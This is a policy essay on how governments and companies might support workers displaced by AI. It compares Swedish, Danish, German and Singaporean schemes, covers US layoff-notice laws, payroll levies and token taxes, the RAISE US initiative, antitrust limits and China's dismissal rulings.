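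Signing an agreement does not guarantee help either. In Andersson's data, 78 per cent of manual workers who received notice worked for member firms, and 64 per cent of those took part, so half of all manual workers under notice had no coach. The state council now covers people at other firms, but offers only the basic package. Members of the unions' and employers' councils may also get help before formal notice, longer support and cash. In Germany, most private workplaces have no works council, so nobody there can force the employer to negotiate. Singapore's credits go to citizens, although foreigners make up more than a third of its workforce.

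School-leavers and graduates who have never had a job are the hardest to cover, because most of these rights depend on past employment. The Swedish study grant normally requires eight years of work in the past fourteen. Denmark is a partial exception, since new graduates who promptly join an unemployment fund can receive a reduced benefit. If AI mainly leads firms to hire fewer beginners, as the American payroll records suggest, schemes designed for dismissed workers will miss most of the people it harms.

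### Could other countries copy them?

Displaced workers lose less in Scandinavia than in southern Europe. *The Unequal Consequences of Job Loss across Countries* (Bertheau et al., 2023) applied one method to records from seven European countries. In Italy, Spain and Portugal, displaced workers' earnings were about 30 per cent below their old level, roughly three times the loss in Denmark and Sweden. Using one method matters because a comparison of two earlier national studies would have suggested that Italians lost less than Danes.

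Countries that spent more on helping the unemployed find work had smaller losses in this comparison, which is some support for the Danish approach. But a comparison of seven countries can't separate the effect of that spending from other differences between them. Pay in Denmark varies less from job to job than in most countries, so a dismissed worker who starts again near the bottom loses less, with or without a training course. French workers' losses were also close to Scandinavian ones, although France has neither Sweden's job security councils nor Denmark's rules on dismissal. A small average loss can also include large losses for some workers. Sweden has had its councils since the 1970s, yet some of the Swedish workers whom Athey and colleagues followed lost heavily.

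Sceptics argue that these systems need strong unions and so won't work in countries where unions are weak. They are right about the parts that unions negotiate. Swedish employers joined the levy because unions bargained for it across whole industries, and German firms pay for transfer companies because their works councils can delay job cuts. Few private-sector workers in the United States belong to a union, so most firms there would not face this pressure.

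The other arrangements depend less on unions. Denmark's programmes rely on public money and law. Singapore's unions cooperate without much bargaining power, since they rarely strike and have close ties to the ruling party. A government would have to be willing to organise such cooperation. Sweden's state council shows that a public agency can offer coaching to workers who have no union agreement, although Andersson's results are a reason not to expect much from coaching alone. Longer notice has better evidence behind it and needs only a law.

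## What governments and companies would have to do together

American lawmakers have started with layoff notices. By December 2026, New York, Connecticut and California had all changed the notices that large employers must file before a mass layoff so that they cover automation. Notice does not replace lost wages, so a joint response would also need money, organisations to deliver the help, a way to reach people who were never hired, and the power to hold competing firms to the same rules. Most of that does not yet exist in the United States.

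### Information: who loses work, and why

In March 2025, New York's labour department became the first to add a checkbox to its layoff form for employers to tick if "technological innovation or automation" had contributed to the layoffs. Employers who tick it must name the technology. Over the following year, more than 160 companies filed notices and none ticked the box, according to the National Law Review.

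Employers cite AI more readily in public. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) cites a count by Challenger, Gray and Christmas, which tallies layoff announcements. American employers blamed AI for 142,393 job cuts in the first eleven months of 2026, or 21 per cent of all cuts, up from 54,694 in the same months of 2025. The national count and the New York notices cover different places and periods, but the zero in the New York notices is hard to believe in a state with so many banks and insurers.

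Most likely, employers tell each audience what serves their own interests. Investors would rather hear that AI lets a firm manage with fewer people than that the firm hired too many. Giving the same answer on a state form gains the firm nothing and may attract attention from regulators or unions. The announcements therefore probably overstate AI's role, and the notices probably understate it. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer whom Giella interviewed, says New York has never made clear what counts or whether employers must answer.

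California's new law, SB 951, is more specific. A firm that lays off 50 or more people within 30 days at a site with at least 75 workers already had to give 60 days' notice. If AI or other automation caused the layoffs "in whole or in substantial part", the firm must now also report the number, occupations and location of the lost jobs, the functions that machines will take over, and the type of technology, according to the enacted text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026). The state will publish quarterly totals. Giella gives July 2027 as the start date, but the enacted text contains no such delay, and California laws normally take effect on the following 1 January. Connecticut has required employers since 1 October 2026 to state whether layoffs are related to AI or another technological change, according to the law firm Paul Hastings.

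California employers still judge for themselves whether automation was a substantial cause, which can be hard even for an honest firm. At Barclays, cost-cutting, modernisation and AI were all reasons for the same 5,000 job cuts. California's threshold for a "mass layoff" also misses gradual cuts. A company that dismissed 40 people a month from one site for a year would never reach it, and Bessen and colleagues found that Dutch workers left automating firms a few at a time.

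The U.S. Senate's *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025), proposed by Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Mark Warner, would require every listed company and federal agency to report to the Department of Labor each quarter. Each would report how many people it had laid off, hired or begun retraining for reasons "substantially due" to AI, and how many recently occupied posts it had decided not to refill. The department would decide which private companies also had to report, and would publish the results. The bill sets no penalty for failing to report or for reporting incorrectly. Members of the House introduced their own version in June 2026, but neither bill had become law by December.

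The New York experience suggests it would be better to collect facts about firms and leave out their motives. Humlum and Vestergaard did this in Denmark when they compared workplaces that had adopted chatbots with those that had not, and American agencies could do something similar. In a letter published in March 2026, senators asked for AI questions in the main federal household survey (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026). They also asked for the monthly survey of employers to cover the occupations and pay of new hires, and the number of hires, job postings and layoffs directly related to AI.

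Companies already hold much of the data the researchers need. AI developers have records of which firms buy their models, and ADP has records of whom its clients employ. Matching these records firm by firm would show whether heavy users of AI stopped hiring 23-year-olds, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not check. ARI (2025), a policy group, proposes secure, ongoing partnerships for sharing such data, along with government surveys that follow individual workers for years. If sharing is voluntary, however, a company can stop when the results become embarrassing.

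### Money: four ways to pay

Governments could fund support through general taxation. This suits harm with no identifiable culprit, such as a hairdresser losing customers after a car plant automates. It also suits wage insurance, which recovered its cost in the American study of displaced workers over 50. But tax-funded programs depend on political support. Trade Adjustment Assistance ended in 2022 after sixty years, and Sweden's study grants ran out of money while people were still applying.

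A payroll levy is steadier, and Sweden and Singapore both have one. American wages and salaries come to more than $12 trillion a year, so an uncapped levy at Singapore's rate of 0.25 per cent would raise about $30 billion, roughly sixty times what the federal government spends on training vouchers. A levy on pay does make workers more expensive compared with software, but for a clerk earning $40,000 it adds only $100 a year, which is unlikely to affect a decision to replace her.

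American employers already pay something close to a tax on layoffs. States fund unemployment insurance with a payroll tax, and a firm's rate rises when its former staff claim benefits. The state does not have to determine whether automation or a recession caused the layoffs. The charge is weak because states cap the rate and tax only part of each worker's pay, which in California is the first $7,000 a year. A firm at the top rate pays nothing extra for further layoffs, and no firm pays extra for leaving a post empty.

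Some people in the AI industry support a charge on AI use. In 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested that AI companies could pay the government about 3 per cent of their revenue from models. People call this a token tax because developers bill customers by the token, a unit of text. It would be easy to collect because a handful of companies do most of the billing.

A token tax would do little to slow automation and is better understood as a way to raise money. In the worked example from Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, software does a job for 30 per cent of the worker's wage, and the right automation tax is also 30 per cent of the wage. For a $40,000 job, the firm pays $12,000 for the AI and should pay another $12,000 in tax. A token tax of 3 per cent would add only $360. A token tax large enough to match the automation tax would double the price of AI for everyone, including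 a nurse who uses a model to write up her notes.

Bill Gates proposed a "robot tax" almost a decade ago, both to slow automation and to pay for retraining. According to Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026), New York lawmakers have since introduced bills that would tax, or withhold subsidies from, companies that replace workers. With all such taxes, it is hard to decide what to count.

Cabot Bank's cheque department shows how hard it is to decide what an automation tax should apply to. Software read 57 per cent of the cheques, which reduced the number of workers needed by 14 per million cheques a day, or about 39 jobs at the bank's volume of 2.8 million, but the bank laid nobody off. A tax on automated tasks would have applied to more than half of the keying, a tax on jobs saved would have applied to 39 jobs, and a tax on layoffs would have raised nothing. The estimate of 39 was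 possible only because economists spent years studying the bank.

New firms make a tax on replacing workers harder to apply fairly. Suppose an old law firm replaces ten paralegals with AI, and a new one opens across the street with AI and no paralegals. Only the old firm has replaced anyone. If it alone pays the tax, it will lose clients to a rival that never employed paralegals. Brookings reports that Acemoglu, Autor and Simon Johnson propose taxing labour and capital more evenly, which would avoid having to define which firms have replaced workers. But it would also reduce the advantage of machines in general, including those that help workers.

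OpenAI and Anthropic have both discussed ways of giving the public a share of AI's profits. According to Brookings, an OpenAI white paper described a fund that would hold stakes in AI companies for the public, but did not endorse any specific proposal. Anthropic's economic policy framework, published in June 2026, argued for an investment account for every American and some form of wage insurance, which is aimed at workers who lose pay. Paying $1,000 a year to each of some 340 million Americans would cost $340 billion and would replace one-fortieth of a $40,000 salary. Public ownership could spread the gains from AI widely, but it is an expensive way to help the workers AI harms.

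### Delivery: what RAISE US does

The most ambitious American attempt to divide the work between government and companies is the non-profit RAISE US. Gina Raimondo launched it on 25 June 2026 with Eric Holcomb, a former Republican governor of Indiana. It began with over $500 million and aims for $1 billion. Its anchor partners are Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and the OpenAI Foundation, and more than two dozen other companies and charities support it.

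The Rockefeller Foundation's launch statement, *Gina Raimondo and Eric Holcomb Launch RAISE US* (2026), sets out who does what. State governments control credentials, most training money and many of the tax breaks that influence employers, so they adapt their programmes and run pilots. The first four states are Arkansas, Connecticut, Maryland and Utah. Employers help design the pilots and test ways of moving staff into new roles. Funders pay for training providers to expand. A policy unit that takes no corporate money designs and tests new incentives.

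In Arkansas, RAISE US is supporting an AI-powered careers platform that directs students and job-seekers to courses and employers. Maryland is expanding a program that places people in a year of service in fields such as health care or education, and plans a fund for new ways to help people change careers. RAISE US also wants researchers to test wage insurance and short-time compensation, which replaces part of workers' pay when a firm cuts everyone's hours instead of jobs.

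Since the launch, the group has agreed to a $1 million partnership with the National Governors Association to help states develop AI policy, according to the association's *NGA, RAISE US Announce $1 Million Partnership*. The group and the Burning Glass Institute also published the November report on missing white-collar jobs. Six months is too short for a pilot to show whether people kept the jobs they found.

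The planned spending is small relative to the problem. RAISE US plans to spend its first $500 million over three to four years, with participating states sharing the cost of the pilots, according to the financial news site PYMNTS. The full $500 million would train about 110,000 people at Per Scholas's net cost of about $4,500 a person, or about 22,000 at Year Up's cost. Manning and Aguirre counted 6.1 million workers in exposed jobs who would struggle to adapt, and $500 million comes to about $82 for each of them. Holcomb told Politico that even a billion dollars would not meet the need.

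The better justification for RAISE US is that somebody has to find out what works before a government spends tens of billions. Raimondo, who takes this view, expects the federal government to intervene if job losses become concentrated, and hopes officials will then look at the group's results. Holcomb seems to see it differently. In a statement published by the Maryland governor's office, he said this work gets done in states with employers, "not by mandates from Washington". If the federal government never steps in, successful pilots may never be expanded.

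Much then depends on how well RAISE US measures its results. It promises to judge itself by whether workers find and keep good jobs. Armour's committee had similar figures, but nobody could tell from them whether the courses had helped. RAISE US has economists on its advisory board, including Autor and Brynjolfsson, who know how to avoid this problem. They would have to insist on choosing participants by lottery, or on a method nearly as good, and companies that want a success story may not like the results.

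Workers have less say in RAISE US than they had at Armour, where the union had as many committee seats as the company. Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, sits on the RAISE US advisory board. None of the six directors named at the launch came from a union, though none came from a corporate funder either.

### Reach: the people nobody hired

So far, AI's clearest effect in the United States has been on young people whom firms did not hire. Most of the policies that American politicians have discussed apply only when someone loses a job, so they miss this group.

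| Instrument | Effect for someone dismissed | Effect for someone never hired | American position, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layoff notice that covers AI | Warning, and a contact for services | None | In force in New York and Connecticut; enacted in California |
| Severance pay | Cash | None | Compulsory for mass layoffs in New Jersey; mostly voluntary elsewhere |
| Retraining by the employer | Perhaps a new post | None | Voluntary; New Jersey lawmakers have proposed a right to it |
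| Wage insurance | Part of the lost pay | None, because there is no old wage to compare | Federal scheme closed; RAISE US wants to test it |
| Apprenticeships and sectoral training | Some help, less well tested | A way into work | Small programmes; RAISE US plans to expand them |
| Charge on AI use | None directly | Slightly weakens the reason to leave the post empty | Proposed |
| Public investment accounts | Same as everyone else | Same as everyone else | Proposed |

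Earlier versions of California's SB 951 would have required employers to notify the state when they stopped hiring for an occupation because of AI, according to CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026). They would also have given displaced workers at larger firms first claim on other jobs there. Legislators removed both provisions. The enacted law defines a "technological cessation in hiring" but doesn't require employers to report one. Instead, the state's employment department must send the legislature a report on AI and hiring by January 2028.

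The notice might not have covered many cases anyway, because the definition includes only a permanent end to hiring for an occupation. An accountancy firm that cut its yearly graduate intake from 100 to 5 would fall outside the definition because it would still be hiring.

The Hawley and Warner bill has a similar gap. It counts an unfilled post only if somebody held it during the previous quarter. Suppose a firm promotes ten trainees each summer and replaces them with ten graduates. In the year it stops hiring the graduates, it reports ten unfilled posts. The next summer, another ten graduates find no opening, but the firm reports no unfilled posts because they have been empty for a year. The count also leaves out posts that a growing firm would have created but did not. Asking employers about job postings, as the senators' letter proposed, would come closer to measuring the lost openings,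 because postings can fall without anybody leaving.

To reach beginners, whom redundancy schemes miss, governments can pay part of an apprentice's wage or fund places on programmes like Year Up, which had lasting results for people in their early twenties. Brookings suggests large-scale recruitment for nursing and the building trades, which are short of staff and harder to automate. But a young woman who trained for office work may not want to be an electrician. A wage subsidy for beginners deals directly with the problem in the earlier example of the junior accountant, though it would have to cover most of the $35,000 a year that AI added to the cost of training her. For a million young people a year, that is up to $35 billion.

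### Authority: why competitors cannot agree to hold back

If the seven firms in Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model signed a pact to automate less and kept to it, they would probably be breaking the law in the United States. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a prosecutor would point out that the pact kept the industry's costs and prices higher than they would be if the firms raced to automate.

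If companies agreed to slow their use of AI, wanting to protect workers would be a poor defence under competition law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers had banned competitive bidding on the ground that cut-price engineering was dangerous. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether they were right, because the argument that competition itself does harm should be made to Congress. Competition law also covers agreements to hold back technology, and a pact on AI would look similar to two earlier cases. In 1969 the US government sued the big American car makers for agreeing to hold back pollution-control equipment, and the case was settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing not to compete on cleaning exhaust gases better than the rules required.

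Firms can still do a lot together. They can pool money for training, as the plumbing contractors did in 1956, as long as they do not use the fund to fix wages. They can also bargain jointly with a union over staffing, because American law exempts most collective bargaining from the antitrust rules. The port of New York's guarantee to its dockers was such a bargain.

The Supreme Court set limits on the exemption in *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965). A small coal company alleged that the miners' union and the largest producers had agreed to impose high wages on every mine, including small ones that could not afford the machines needed to cover those wages. The court held that a union loses its protection if it conspires with one set of employers to force terms on others. So the big banks and a union could agree on how the banks' own clerks use AI, but could not agree to impose those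 terms on smaller banks. Few clerks have a union, however. An earlier Brookings study found that the occupations most exposed to AI tend to be the least unionised.

*Pennington* confirmed that competitors may lobby together, even for a law that would hurt their rivals. Antitrust law stops American firms from promising each other to automate more slowly, but they can jointly ask Congress to make them all do it. Congress could instead exempt such agreements from antitrust law, but that would be worse, because the firms would set the limits themselves and, in the model, each would still gain by cheating.

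State legislatures have seldom used their authority to limit automation. In 2025 Illinois prohibited the use of AI in place of community college teachers and mental health professionals. California defines community college faculty as human, and since 2024 several states have required human judgement in sensitive decisions such as health insurance claims. These laws mostly protect patients and students, and indirectly some licensed professionals. Secretaries and office clerks, who make up most of Manning and Aguirre's vulnerable group, don't need a licence to work, so legislatures can't protect them by limiting licences to people.

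China has gone further through its ordinary labour law. The Labour Contract Law lets an employer dismiss a worker if there is a major change in the "objective circumstances" on which the contract was based and the two sides cannot agree on new terms. In December 2025 Beijing's labour authorities publicised an arbitration case about a worker who had collected map data by hand until the company automated the work and dismissed him. The arbitrators ruled the dismissal unlawful because adopting AI was the company's own business decision, not a major change in objective circumstances.

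This changes the cost of automating. Lawful severance in China is usually a month's pay for each year of service, and compensation for unlawful dismissal is double that. Someone who had earned 10,000 yuan a month for fifteen years would receive 300,000 yuan instead of 150,000, so the employer has a reason to offer retraining or another post first. Unlike American precedents, arbitration rulings do not bind later cases, and employers can still avoid the cost by not hiring. But the Chinese approach needs no new tax, agency or definition of a task. It does need a general rule that employers must justify a dismissal, and most American workers are not covered by one.

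### Whole packages

Since no single policy covers everyone, several organisations have published packages of measures. Brookings sorts the measures into four types. "Brakes", like the Illinois law, slow the replacement of workers. "Steers" influence what employers and workers choose, for example through government purchases from firms whose AI helps staff do more. "Buffers" soften the effects of job loss through unemployment insurance, wage insurance and training. "Shifts" change the place of paid work in people's lives through a shorter working week or public ownership of AI wealth.

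Sorting measures into these four types makes it harder to pass off one type as another. A company that offers a buffer, such as a retraining course, has not slowed automation. Brookings does not estimate what the four types would cost or say which a government with limited money should drop. That choice matters because the types can work against each other. For example, a brake that keeps clerks in their jobs weakens efforts to steer workers towards nursing.

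The Economic Policy Institute's *A worker-centered approach to policy in the era of AI* identifies the main problem as the imbalance of power between businesses and workers, and calls for employees to have a real say in how employers use AI. The Leadership Now Project's *Business Plan for America* instead favours faster adoption of new technology and a labour market in which firms can easily create jobs and workers can easily move. The two approaches are closer in principle than they look in American politics, since Denmark combines easy dismissal with strong unions, though it also has a large public budget. In November 2026 Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* argued that uncertainty about the speed and scale of job losses does not justify delaying help for workers.

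### The case for waiting

There are good reasons to doubt that. Payroll data show no broad loss of jobs from AI, and the careful Danish study found no effect on users' pay. Forecasts also have a poor record. The economist Larry Summers quipped that forecasters should never put a date and a prediction in the same sentence, according to another Brookings article. When President Trump was asked in June 2026 whether truck drivers could lose their jobs to AI, he replied "Right now, they're not", according to ABC News' *AI is plowing through the workplace* (2026). A government that acts on a wrong forecast could tax useful tools or train thousands of people for jobs that are automated next.

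Uncertainty about mass displacement is a much stronger argument against some measures than others. An automation tax or a ban costs the economy something from the day it starts, even if mass displacement never happens. Wage insurance costs almost nothing if few people lose good jobs, because few people claim it. The same is true of longer unemployment benefits that begin only when unemployment passes a set level. Uncertainty is a reason to prefer this kind of help, and to pass it before anyone needs it, since legislators in a crisis rarely have time to design it well.

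Training trials also take years to show results. Project QUEST's students did not earn more than the comparison group until the third year, so if the United States wants to know in 2030 which courses help displaced secretaries, it has to begin the trials now. Surveys can't wait either, because no agency can go back later and ask firms how many graduates they hired in 2026.

### The risk that companies write the rules

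RAISE US takes money from the firms whose products may cause the harm, some of which were preparing to go public when it launched, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted. It is also looking at changes to corporate taxes. Raimondo sits with OpenAI's head of policy for the United States and Canada on a task force that is preparing recommendations on AI and work, according to the *Preliminary Findings Task Force Report* (2026) from SCSP, a Washington think tank. None of this is improper, but it gives the companies a voice at each stage that graduates who cannot find a first job do not have.

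The most likely result is a set of sensible but limited policies that cost companies little, such as retraining subsidies. If a state pays employers $5,000 for each person they retrain, and half of those people would have been retrained anyway, each extra trainee costs the public $10,000. Half of that money pays companies for training they would have done without the subsidy. Some of Sweden's study grants also paid for study that would have happened anyway, but that money went to students.

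The companies' defenders can reply that an idea is no worse for having come from Anthropic or OpenAI. Wage insurance is among the best-supported measures for older displaced workers, and Amodei's token tax would fall on Anthropic itself. Excluding the companies would also mean losing their data, job vacancies and money, and no American government has offered to replace the money. Barring corporate funding for the policy unit was a sensible precaution, but it would do more to publish every pilot's design before it starts and its results whatever they are, because funders could then no longer hide failures.
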